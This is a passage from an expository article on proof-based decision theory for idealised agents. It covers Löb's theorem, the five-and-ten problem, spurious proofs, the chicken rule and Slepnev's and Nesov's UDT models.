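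Critch and colleagues describe a version of the regress that involves proofs instead of simulations. An agent seems to have to prove that it proves that it proves, and so on, which would take an infinitely long proof. The sentence S in Löb's theorem avoids this because it refers to its own provability, so one finite sentence replaces the infinite series. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise uses Löb's theorem to resolve the apparent regress between two programs that each wait to prove something about the other.

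Critch and colleagues admit that this may be unsatisfying, since the meaning of S is hard to relate to anything the agents do. They conjecture, but do not prove, that Löb's theorem has a more intuitive proof that refers to itself as a whole. It would start with "this proof is a proof of P", infer that P is provable, and then use the theorem's condition to conclude P.

### The halting problem and Gödel's second theorem

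The idea of a program that does the opposite of what it predicts is close to Turing's proof that no procedure solves the halting problem. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any given program eventually stops. We could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, stops if H predicts that P will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that P will stop. H would be wrong about P, so H can't exist.

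Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but we can still predict a particular program that finishes, such as D(), by running a copy of it. Nesov notes that a program can also use Turing's trick against ordinary predictors if it has the resources to work out their predictions before it acts. D() can do this to anyone who relies on T-proofs of up to N characters, but not to someone who finds a longer proof.

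Without the length limit, D() does run forever, as the commenter expected. It goes through all T-proofs in order, returning 2 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 2. If T is consistent, it never finds either, by the same argument as before. Each check takes a finite time and involves no nested simulation, so D() runs forever only because neither proof exists.

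Amit Sahai gives a similar program in a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. The program searches for a proof about whether it will stop, and then does the opposite. Sahai uses it to show that a consistent theory of this kind can neither prove nor disprove some statements.

T also can't prove that the unlimited version of D() runs forever. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, so the program finds a proof and stops. The program therefore runs forever exactly when T is consistent, and T can prove this equivalence. So if T could prove that the program never stops, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent T. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson makes the same argument about a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the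 standard axioms of set theory.

*Math for AI safety* points out that Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's. T proves that 0 ≠ 1, so in T the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the first statement, it also proves 0 = 1, so T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

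If an agent acts, T still proves which action it takes, because the agent's run has finished. Whether the agent can find that proof before acting depends on what it would do with the proof.

### Which programs cannot find the proof

The argument about D() applies to any program that acts against proofs of its own output. Suppose a program returns something other than *a* whenever it finds a T-proof that it returns *a*. If it found such a proof, it would return a different output, and T would prove that output as well, so T would be inconsistent.

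An updateless agent that simply returns the action with the best payoff it can prove has no instruction to act against a proof of its own output. A programmer can add one, such as the chicken rule: if the agent finds a proof in T that it doesn't take some action, it immediately takes that action. The premise that no computation can prove its own output should therefore be replaced with a narrower one: if T is consistent, a program that would act against a T-proof of its own output cannot find such a proof.

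## The five-and-ten problem

Without an instruction such as the chicken rule, an updateless agent might prove which action it will take, and then prove anything about the actions it won't take. The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong. An agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and some agents that reason by proof take the $5.

### Slepnev's agent

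Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it and wrote *AI cooperation in practice*, described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). It has the source code of both A() and U(), and it searches for proofs of conditionals that link an action to a payoff:

```
A():
    check every string of up to N characters
        if one is a T-proof of "if A() = a then U() = u", record a and u
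    return the recorded action with the highest recorded payoff
```

In Newcomb's problem, this agent finds the short proofs of both payoffs that follow from the code of U(), and takes one box.

For the five-and-ten problem, we can label the actions 5 and 10:

```
U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    if A() = 10, return 10
```

Slepnev's agent takes the $10 if N is large enough to include the proofs that work out each action's payoff from this code. The agent then records a payoff of 10 for taking the $10, so the highest payoff it records is at least 10. T has proved that if the agent takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, it gets that payoff. The agent does take that action, so the action must really pay that much, or T would have proved something false about a finished run and would be inconsistent. Only the $10 bill pays at least 10, so that is the one the agent takes.

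Spurious conditionals don't mislead this agent. Suppose T had a short proof that A() ≠ 10. T could then prove in a few more lines that taking the $10 pays a billion dollars, so the agent would take the $10, contradicting the proof. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* describes an agent that goes wrong through the same reasoning. It knows it will never take the $5, infers that taking the $5 would pay any amount, and takes it. But if T is consistent, an agent that would act on this inference can't find the initial proof that it won't take the $5. Slepnev's agent is therefore like D(), even though its code doesn't refer to proofs of its own output.

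We have just proved that the agent takes the $10, but the agent can't use our proof because T can't prove its own consistency. Without knowing that T is consistent, the agent can't rule out finding a better payoff for the $5.

If the genuine proof about the $10 is longer than the limit N, the agent may find only the proof that taking the $5 pays $5, and so take the $5. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev calls the limit a magic constant, because nobody can work out the right value from the universe program alone. Without a limit, an exhaustive search never ends, so the agent has to stop once it has found enough to make a choice, and it may find a spurious proof before a genuine one.

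### Taking the $5 because of a proof

Consider an agent that goes through T-proofs one at a time until it finds one that gives a different payoff for each action, then takes the action with the higher payoff. Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

```
1. T proves P.                        supposition
2. A() finds the proof, so A() = 5.   from line 1 and the code of A()
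3. U() = 5.                           from line 2 and the code of U()
4. If A() = 5 then U() = 5.           from line 3
5. If A() = 10 then U() = 0.          from line 2, since A() is not 10
6. P                                  from lines 4 and 5
7. If T proves P, then P.             from lines 1 to 6
```

If T can prove line 7, then by Löb's theorem T proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

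P is true, so the agent hasn't made a logical mistake. The first half of P is informative, and we can confirm it from the code of U(). The second half is true only vacuously, because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 pays nothing, and it can prove that only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and point out that the agent can't fix the problem by thinking longer.

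*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a cruder version of the problem, in which the agent takes any action it has proved it will take, much like L() in the previous section. The agent in our derivation has no such rule. It responds only to payoffs, and line 5 assigns a low payoff to taking the $10.

### Whether the agent finds P first

The disputed step is line 2. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that T may prove P without the agent ever reaching that proof. The agent stops at the first pair of payoffs it proves, and it might first prove a pair that favors the $10. To prove line 2, T would have to rule out every such earlier proof. Showing that no provable statement has a shorter disproof would be enough, but T can't prove this in general, because it would imply that T is consistent.

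Swapping the two actions also shows that something is missing. Let P* be "if A() = 10 then U() = 10, and if A() = 5 then U() = 0". The same seven lines, with 5 and 10 exchanged, would show that the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, notes that T would be inconsistent if both derivations worked. So T can prove line 2 for at most one of them, and which one depends on the agent's search order.

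Suppose the agent checks short proofs first. The proof that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 10 takes only a few lines. If the agent finds it before a proof of any other pair of payoffs, it takes the $10. P is then false, because taking the $10 pays 10 and not 0, and a consistent T has no proof of P of any length.

But for some agents, line 2 is easy to prove. Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $5 if it finds any proof, up to some maximum length, that the $5 pays more than the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. It also finds the honest proof, but this has no effect because the agent keeps looking for a proof that favors the $5. If the maximum length is large enough, the agent always takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by treating the two actions differently.

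Benson-Tilsen removes the difficulty in another way, by giving the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly reports whether T proves any given statement. For each action, the agent asks about the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that T proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, choosing the $10 in a tie.

Suppose the agent first asks whether T proves a payoff of 5 for the $5 bill, and first asks whether T proves a payoff of 0 for the $10 bill. T proves that taking the $5 pays 5, so the agent records 5. If T also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", the agent records 0 for the $10 and takes the $5, which makes that conditional vacuously true. T can therefore prove from the code that if the conditional is provable in T, it is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves the conditional, and the agent takes the $5.

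If the agent had tried 10 before 0 for the $10 bill, it would have taken the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves a general result about how the choice depends on the order in which the agent tries payoffs. In our example, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5. If it tries 0 first for both bills, it takes the $10 for a bad reason. In this case, T proves that A() ≠ 5, so the agent records a spurious payoff of 0 for the $5.

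Benson-Tilsen also shows that trying the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only strategy that guarantees the best action whatever the actual payoffs are. If T refuted an action, the agent would record the highest possible payoff for that action and take it, so this strategy works like the chicken rule.

### A malicious proof searcher

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev constructed an agent that takes the $5 even though it checks its proofs correctly and has no built-in preference for either bill. The agent receives a proof p from another program, Q():

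```
A(p):
    if p is a T-proof that action a pays u and any other action pays at most u, return a
    otherwise, choose in some other way

U():
    if A(Q()) = 5, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Slepnev uses Q() because a proof about A(p) would have to contain the whole text of p. A proof can't contain a copy of itself along with other text, but it can contain the code of a program that generates the proof.

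Let X be the statement "if A(Q()) = 5 then U() = 5, and otherwise U() is at most 5". Q() searches all T-proofs in order and returns the first proof of X. If T proves X, then Q() finds a proof, A() accepts it and returns 5, and U() returns 5. This makes X true, although its second half is true only vacuously. T can prove from the three programs that if T proves X, then X is true, so by Löb's theorem T proves X. Q() therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes the $5.

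Search order doesn't matter here, because Q() never returns a proof of anything else. Vladimir Nesov observed in the comments on the post that Q() differs from an ordinary proof search only in rejecting honest arguments, which is enough to ensure that a spurious proof exists. Someone who can choose which valid proofs the agent sees can get it to take any action.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* accepts that the Löb argument works for an agent that looks only for P, but dismisses the case as uninteresting because such an agent could never take the $10. This objection doesn't apply to Slepnev's A(), which would accept a valid proof in favor of either bill, since only the program that supplies the proofs is biased.

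Slepnev also explains how a programmer could introduce such a bias by accident. Suppose U() runs a long computation before it returns 10. A non-spurious proof about the $10 has to include that computation, but a spurious proof in favor of the $5 can leave it out. If the programmer makes the search start with actions that are likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious proof first. If the computation ends in 0 instead of 10, taking the $5 is correct, but the agent may still take it because of a spurious proof.

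Demski and Garrabrant go further and say that when the universe is hard enough to predict, the shortest proof will be spurious. The Löb argument doesn't establish this for an agent that accepts the first proof in favor of either action, because T still has to prove that no other proof comes first. A commenter on Slepnev's post asked whether someone could rewrite U() so that an agent searching proofs in order of length would find a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know, and when another commenter proposed a way, he objected that the agent might find a different proof earlier.

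### Agents that do not compare actions

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a similar agent that avoids the problem. It takes an action a only if it has proved "if A() = a then G", where G is the statement that the agent achieves some goal. Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that this agent relies only on a conditional about the action it takes. Slepnev's 2010 agent also relies on conditionals about the actions it rejects, which are vacuously true because it doesn't take those actions.

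Suppose the goal is to get at least $7. To take the $5, the agent would have to prove "if A() = 5 then U() is at least 7". Taking the $5 would make that statement false, because U() would be only 5, so a sound T has no such proof. The agent can prove that taking the $10 achieves the goal, so it can take it. A spurious proof that the $10 pays nothing wouldn't stop the agent, because it never compares the two bills.

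However, somebody has to choose the goal. If the goal is to get at least $5, the agent may take the $5 instead of the $10. If it is to get at least $11, the agent has no reason to take either bill, provided T is sound.

We could instead give the agent a fallback action and have it switch only if it proves that another action pays more. Fallenstein calls such an agent a meliorizer. This seems more realistic than looking for the best action, since an agent in a complicated world can rarely prove that an action is optimal. But the meliorizer still has to compare two actions. If its fallback is the $10, it works like Demski and Garrabrant's agent and can switch to the $5 because of a spurious proof.

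### Discarding conditionals with shorter refutations

Another approach is to keep comparing actions but filter out the spurious conditionals. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested ignoring a conditional if its if-clause has a refutation shorter than any proof of the conditional itself. (The commenter would also ignore it if its then-clause has a shorter proof.)

This gives the right answer in a simple case. Suppose the agent takes the $5, and the shortest proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" first shows that A() ≠ 10. This refutation of A() = 10 is shorter than the whole proof, so the agent ignores the conditional. The intended conditional, "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", has a proof of a few lines, probably shorter than any argument about what the agent does, so the agent keeps it.

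Slepnev replied that he could make this test fail by changing the formal system so that some proofs are longer than others. For example, we could require every proof of a conditional that begins "if A() = 10" to end with a billion meaningless characters. T would still prove the same statements. Suppose the agent takes the $5 if the test leaves it with no conditionals about the $10. If T has a proof that A() ≠ 10 with fewer than a billion characters, the test removes every conditional about the $10, genuine or spurious. The agent then takes the $5, so A() ≠ 10.

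T can prove this implication from the rules about proof length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If a billion characters is long enough for that theorem to apply, T does have such a proof, and the agent takes the $5. If it isn't, we could choose a larger number. Whether the test works therefore depends on how we write proofs down, which shouldn't affect what an action pays.

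The same commenter suggested accepting conditionals that T can prove without examining A(). This works for the versions of Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem above, because U() calls A() by name. But Slepnev pointed out that the agent may have to find copies of itself in U(). If the predictor uses a differently written program, the agent has to examine its own code to prove that the two programs give the same answer.

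The proof-length test also fails when the if-clause has no refutation at all. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes two programs that can consult a provability oracle:

```
U():
    if A() = 2, return 5
    if T is consistent, return 10
    otherwise, return 0

A():
    if T proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", return 1
    otherwise, return 2
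```

T proves that action 1 gives U() = 0, although we would expect it to give 10, since T is consistent. Suppose that A() = 1. A() returns 1 only if T proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", so T must prove this. T can also prove that this proof exists, so it proves that A() = 1, and therefore that U() = 10. But U() returns 10 only if T is consistent, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T must then be inconsistent, so U() returns 0. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".

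T can't refute the if-clause, though. If T proved that A() ≠ 1, it would also prove that some statement is unprovable in T. Since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, T would again have proved its own consistency. T also can't prove that U() = 0, since the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The test therefore keeps the conditional on which action 1 yields 0.

The argument for that conditional goes backwards, from the agent's action to the proof search that would have caused it. In one of Pearl's causal graphs, we would cut the arrows into the action before asking about its effects, so we couldn't infer anything about the search by supposing a different action. The post concludes that we don't yet have a good equivalent of this operation for logical proofs.

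## How an updateless agent keeps its own action unprovable

The agents that took the $5 because of a spurious proof could all prove that they wouldn't take the $10. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov found an instruction that prevents this: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." It is called the chicken rule, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

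In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev built the rule into a complete agent:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        if T proves "A() ≠ a", return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u such that T proves "if A() = a then U() = u"
        if there is no such payoff, give up
    return the action with the highest payoff found
```

The agent needs a provability oracle to find out what T proves. Slepnev gets one from a halting oracle, which correctly determines whether a program ever stops. The agent uses the halting oracle to check whether a search through all T-proofs for a proof of a given statement would ever stop.

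One commenter doubted that this was well defined, since a halting oracle can't answer questions about programs that call it, and A() is such a program. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs. They search for proofs of statements that mention A(), but they don't run A(). T needs very few assumptions about the oracle, perhaps only that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

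### One box, with proof

Slepnev tries the agent on Newcomb's problem. The universe program, equivalent to the one we began with, calls A() once for the prediction and once for the choice. Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** T proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000".

As before, both payoffs follow from the code of U() without looking inside A(). T requires only that both calls to A() return the same value, so the oracle must not change its answers.

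**Lemma 2.** If T is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose T proved "if A() = 1 then U() = 42". Combined with the payoff from Lemma 1, this would give two different payoffs for the same action, so T would prove A() ≠ 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, unless it had already returned 2 because T also proved A() ≠ 2. Either way, the agent would take an action that T had proved it doesn't take, so T would be unsound. The same argument works for action 2.

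If T is sound, the chicken rule never makes the agent act. The agent then looks for payoffs, finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, and takes one box.

A commenter pointed out that a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, without any proofs. But Slepnev's A() has no instructions about boxes, and the same code works for many other universe programs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, for example, both players run the same code and send the oracle the same queries. T can therefore prove that they act alike and that cooperating gives higher utility, so the agent cooperates.

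In the five-and-ten problem, T proves from the code of U() that taking the $5 gives U() = 5 and taking the $10 gives U() = 10. If T also proved a different value for either action, it could refute that action, so a sound T proves no such value, and the agent takes the $10. The earlier argument assumed that T proves P, which includes "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", and inferred that the agent takes the $5. That inference now fails. If T proves P, it also proves A() ≠ 10, so the chicken rule makes the agent take the $10 (or, if T refutes both actions, whichever it checks first). T can no longer show that P is true if provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

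The agent gives up if T proves no payoff for some action, and Slepnev acknowledges that it is easy to write a universe program that causes this. A commenter suggested counting such actions as worth 0. Slepnev thought this would work but didn't want to call the resulting agent optimal. He claims only that the agent takes whichever action T proves optimal, if there is one.

### Why T has to be sound

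Slepnev first wrote that a rival conditional would make T inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. Consistency was enough for the contrarian program D(), because T can prove the output of any ordinary program that has finished running. But A() consults an oracle, and T can prove only some of the oracle's answers. When the oracle answers that T proves a statement, T can prove this by checking the proof, but T can't prove an answer that a statement is unprovable in T, because that would prove T's own consistency.

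Suppose the agent checks action 1 before action 2. If T proved A() ≠ 1, then T could also prove that such a proof exists and, from the agent's code, that A() = 1, so T would be inconsistent. For action 1, we therefore need only assume that T is consistent.

For action 2, T's consistency isn't enough to rule out a proof that A() ≠ 2. If T proved A() ≠ 2, it could also prove that this proof exists. But the agent reaches action 2 only if T doesn't prove A() ≠ 1, and T can't prove that no such proof exists. So T can't derive A() = 2, and we get no contradiction.

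This goes wrong for the theory T, formed by adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, T is consistent too, because Peano arithmetic can't refute the added axiom. But T is unsound, because the axiom is false.

```
1. T proves that T is inconsistent.        from the added axiom
2. T proves "T proves A() ≠ 1".            an inconsistent theory proves everything
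3. T proves A() = 1.                       from line 2 and the chicken rule
4. T proves A() ≠ 2.                       from line 3
5. T does not prove A() ≠ 1.               from line 3, since T is consistent
6. A() = 2                                 from lines 4 and 5, by the chicken rule
```

The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, without ever comparing payoffs.

Commenters on the post worked out that the chicken rule never makes a two-action agent act if and only if T remains consistent when we add the axiom that T is consistent. Every sound theory meets this condition, so it is simpler to assume that T is sound.

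Our proof that A() = 1 in Newcomb's problem assumes that T is sound, which T can't prove about itself. If the agent uses Peano arithmetic, we can carry out the proof in the set theory ZFC. One commenter argued that the proof must be mistaken, because the agent could use any sound theory that proves A() = 1 as its T, and the chicken rule would then make it return 2. The reply was that the agent's theory is different from the one we use for the proof. If the agent used ZFC, we would have to assume that ZFC is sound, and we would need a stronger theory.

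### Models as counterfactual worlds

Suppose the agent asks what would happen if it took both boxes. "A() = 2" is false, but a sound T doesn't refute it, so T together with "A() = 2" is consistent and explosion can't start. The same holds for every action the agent can take. Unlike the output of D(), this agent's action stays unprovable in T even after the agent has acted. In Slepnev's words, the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

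We can also describe the situations the agent's supposition is about. A model of T is a collection of objects, together with a meaning for "0", "next", addition and multiplication, that makes all of T's axioms true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model. The natural numbers are a model of Peano arithmetic, but there are others, called nonstandard models, which contain the natural numbers and additional numbers larger than all of them.

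The completeness theorem also implies that T proves a statement exactly when it is true in every model of T. So T proves "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000" exactly when U() = 1,000 in every model of T where A() = 2. These models are the agent's counterfactual worlds, and the agent accepts a payoff for an action only if the payoff is the same in every model where it takes that action.

This avoids several difficulties with impossible worlds. The models obey classical logic and every theorem of T, so 0 never equals 1 in any of them, and $1,000 never equals $1,000,000. The agent considers all the models, so nobody has to rank them by closeness. T proves that the agent's and the predictor's calls to A() return the same value, so nobody has to decide by hand whether the predictor's copy changes with the agent.

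But the agent really returns 1, so something must be false in a model where A() = 2. T proves that A() follows its code, so A() follows its code in every model and can return 2 only by comparing payoffs or by the chicken rule. Comparing payoffs would make it return 1, because T's proofs of the honest payoffs exist in every model, and T can prove that any rival payoff would trigger the chicken rule. So A() must return 2 by the chicken rule, which means that "T proves A() ≠ 2", though actually false, is true in every model where A() = 2.

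In reality T has no such proof. T expresses "T proves A() ≠ 2" as the claim that some number codes a proof of A() ≠ 2, and in these models one of the additional numbers meets that definition. That number doesn't correspond to any finite list of statements that someone could check.

So when the agent considers taking both boxes, it considers worlds where T proves that it doesn't take both boxes, and it takes them because of that proof. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem because the payoffs don't depend on what T proves.

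### Fallenstein's odd counterfactuals

Benja Fallenstein found a variant of the five-and-ten problem where it does do harm. In dollars, we can write it like this:

```
U():
    if A() = 2, return 5
    if T proves "A() ≠ 1", return 0
    otherwise, return 10
```

Slepnev's agent takes action 2 and gets $5, although action 1 looks better. If the agent took action 1, a sound T would have no proof that it didn't, so the agent should get $10. A program that always returned 1 would get $10 if T is consistent.

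Let Q be the statement "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".

```
1. T proves Q.                                   supposition
2. A() = 1                                       supposition
3. If the chicken rule did not apply, A()        from line 1 and the code
   found payoffs of 0 and 5 and returned 2.
4. The chicken rule made A() return 1.           from lines 2 and 3
5. T proves A() ≠ 1.                             from line 4
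6. U() = 0                                       from lines 2 and 5
7. If A() = 1 then U() = 0, which is Q.          from lines 2 to 6
8. If T proves Q, then Q.                        from lines 1 to 7
```

Line 3 holds because T can prove only one payoff for an action it doesn't refute. T can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem T proves Q. The agent therefore finds a payoff of 0 for action 1 and a payoff of 5 for action 2, and returns 2. (Fallenstein's original proof concerns an agent without an explicit chicken rule, which has the same effect built into its search order.)

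T doesn't prove Q by refuting A() = 1, so Q isn't spurious in the sense of the last section. Q holds in every model of T where A() = 1, but there the agent takes action 1 only because of the chicken rule, so U() returns 0. We wanted to know what U() would return if the agent took action 1 in the ordinary way, but T has no model in which it does.

Fallenstein is particularly concerned that we get no warning of the mistake. If T proves no payoff for an action, the agent gives up, and we know not to rely on it. Here, though, T proves exactly one payoff for each action. The agent even chooses optimally by Slepnev's standard, since it takes the action that T proves better, so that standard is only as reliable as the models it depends on.

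The argument needs the agent and U() to refer to the same theory. It fails if the agent's theory is stronger than the one in U(), though we could then write a new U() about the stronger theory. Payoffs rarely depend on what Peano arithmetic proves about the agent, but other agents may search for proofs, and then the odd models matter in more ordinary problems.

Suppose two agents of Slepnev's kind play a Prisoner's Dilemma and are identical except that, when applying the chicken rule, one checks "cooperate" first and the other checks "defect" first. In some models of T, "T is inconsistent" is true, so T counts as proving every statement. In those models, the chicken rule makes each agent take the first action it checks, so one cooperates and the other defects. T therefore can't prove that the two agents act alike, and the argument for cooperation between exact copies doesn't apply to them.

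### Objections to the rule

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack and argues that contradictions can arise without any proof about the agent's action. Imagine an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it, and always does so then. We might be able to prove from its brain scans that it will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. If we then suppose that it chooses 10, it must have pictured 10 and not 5. This contradicts the scans, so we can prove any payoff we like for choosing 10. The post makes the same point with a predictor in place of the mental picture.

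This doesn't work against Slepnev's agent if the facts about the scans are theorems of T. If T proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that it pictures 10 whenever it chooses 10, then T also proves that it doesn't choose 10. The oracle reports every theorem of T, regardless of proof order, so the chicken rule applies. A sound T therefore can't prove both facts.

The example does show that an observer with the scans, who knows more than T does, can refute A() = 10 and then prove that anything follows from it. The post's more general complaint also seems right. The rule prevents one kind of contradiction but doesn't specify how to construct counterfactuals, and Fallenstein's problem shows that a consistent supposition can still be the wrong one.

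Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. His own theorem partly answers the objection, since the only search order it supports works like the chicken rule. He takes the theorem as slight evidence that an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs can't avoid some such handicap.

He also asks whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The proof of Lemma 2 relies on what the agent would do if T refuted an action, so without the rule, T might refute one. But someone who trusts T knows that the rule never makes the agent act, so it may look like dead code. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether the agent would recognize the rule's purpose.

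The chicken rule keeps T from refuting any action, so the agent has to compare their payoffs. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed dropping the rule and having the agent ignore any action that T refutes, then choose the best of the rest. The reply was that if T proved A() = 1, this agent would return 1 whatever the payoffs were, because every other action had been ruled out. It would be deducing what it will do from the laws of nature instead of working out what it should do.

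### Agents other than oneself

A more serious limitation appears when we ask about an agent that doesn't contain the rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of proof-based UDT that takes the code of an environment E() and an agent A() and recommends a policy for that agent. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries the policies in turn and returns the first one that T proves would lead to that outcome.

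In one of their blackmail examples, an honest researcher can predict an AI system from its original code and will release a destructive computer virus only if confident that the system would pay $100 million to stop it. If the researcher releases the virus and the system refuses to pay, the system loses $150 million. The algorithm starts with the best outcome, which is losing nothing. T proves that refusing leads to this outcome, so the algorithm recommends refusing. T doesn't prove the same about paying, because a system that would pay gets blackmailed.

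When this algorithm is the agent, it doesn't need a separate chicken rule, because trying the best outcome first has the same effect. So if T is sound, it doesn't refute any of the agent's policies.

Now suppose the agent is a program that always returns "Low". The environment yields 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". T can prove from the program's code that it doesn't return "Medium", so T also proves that returning "Medium" would yield 3. If the algorithm considers "Medium" before "High", it recommends "Medium", even though "High" yields more. Explosion occurs again because the program has no rule that prevents T from proving what the program returns.

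Soares and Fallenstein describe the earlier success as "self-referential trickery". They also wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a simple program would get if it "chose" something else, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent. Even if only real choosers have alternatives, an ordinary program could weigh its options at length and still halt with an output that T can prove, and we might well want to know whether it chose badly. The chicken rule helps an agent make its own decision, but it doesn't help an observer judge another agent's decision.

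### Hiding the agent from T

Nesov at first thought the chicken rule had solved a long-standing problem, because it turns a theory of the actual world into a consistent theory of what follows from each action. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he then added that the construction was less interesting than he had hoped. We could get much the same result by replacing the agent with another program that T can't analyze but a stronger theory can prove equivalent to the original.

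Take a program A() that simply returns 1. We can replace it with this one:

```
B():
    if T proves 0 = 1, return 2
    otherwise, return 1
```

B() returns 1 as long as T is consistent, and a theory that includes the consistency of T as an axiom can prove this. T itself can't prove that B() returns 1, so T together with "B() = 2" is consistent. If T is sound, it can't prove that B() returns 2 either. If we replace both calls to A() in the Newcomb program with B(), T proves that returning 1 pays $1,000,000 and returning 2 pays $1,000, as we wanted.

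But we had to find both calls. Suppose we replace A() where the agent acts but not where the predictor runs it. T then proves that the prediction is 1 and that returning 2 pays $1,001,000. This is how causal decision theory evaluates taking both boxes. The replacement removes explosion in both cases, but the answer depends on which copies of the agent we replace. As Nesov pointed out, being able to find every instance of the agent in the world would already solve the problem that the construction was meant to solve.

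No one needs to find the copies of an agent with the chicken rule, because the rule runs wherever the agent's code runs. Nesov suggested that an agent might decide to make itself incomprehensible to its own theory in this way. He didn't see how to do this from the outside to an agent whose code we can't change.

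## Agents with limited proof search, and agents written in provability logic

A real program has no provability oracle, so the closest it can come is to search through proofs up to some maximum length. A commenter on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* who helped develop the model recalls that agents with such limits came first, and that the oracle was introduced mainly to avoid choosing an arbitrary limit.

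With an oracle, the agent's action is never provable in T, but an agent without one finishes an ordinary run, and T can prove what it returned by tracing that run. If A() returns 1, then T together with "A() = 2" is inconsistent and proves every claim about the payoff. T also has no model where A() = 2, so we can't interpret the agent's supposition as being about such models. The agent avoids explosion only if every proof that leads to it is too long to find before the agent acts.

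### A chicken rule with a length limit

Nesov arranges this by running the chicken rule for a limited time. He counts steps of the proof search, but we can count characters as before:

```
A():
    check every string of up to K characters
        if one is a T-proof of "A() ≠ a", return a
    check every string of up to M characters
        if one is a T-proof of "if A() = a then U() = u", record a and u
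    return the recorded action with the highest recorded payoff
```

If T is consistent, the first search never finds anything, because the agent would act against any proof it found, as D() does. Consistency is enough here because T can prove that a search failed by checking the strings one at a time, whereas the oracle agent needed T to be sound.

The rule also has to keep spurious conditionals out of the second search. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, M is large enough to allow the intended proofs of both payoffs. Could the agent also find a proof that taking one box pays nothing?

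```
1. If A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000.    honest proof, up to M characters
2. If A() = 1 then U() = 0.            spurious proof, up to M characters
3. 1,000,000 ≠ 0                       T proves this
4. A() ≠ 1                             from lines 1, 2 and 3
```

Together these lines prove that A() ≠ 1. The proof contains two proofs of up to M characters each, plus a constant c characters for the last two lines. If K is at least 2M + c, the first search finds this proof and the agent returns 1. T then proves both A() = 1 and A() ≠ 1. So if T is consistent, there is no spurious proof within M characters. The same argument rules out spurious proofs about taking both boxes, so the agent records only the correct payoffs and takes one box.

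For c to be constant, the agent should consider only a fixed list of payoffs. Otherwise a spurious conditional could contain an enormous number, and T would need a longer proof that the number differs from 1,000,000.

The order of the second search no longer matters. Nesov points out that a contrived proof system might begin its list of theorems with "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000". An agent that acted on the first payoffs it found would take both boxes, making the first conditional true. With K at least 2M + c, no consistent system can list that conditional early enough.

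The rule removes only short proofs about what the agent will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T may still have a short proof that if the agent cooperates, its opponent cooperates. The agent needs only this conditional. Nesov suggests that an agent controls an event when it can't predict the event outright but can predict it given its own decision.

### Choosing the limits

The rule takes a lot of computation, because the first search has to check about the square of the number of strings the second one checks. The more serious problem is that somebody has to choose M without being able to tell from the decision problem how long its genuine proofs are.

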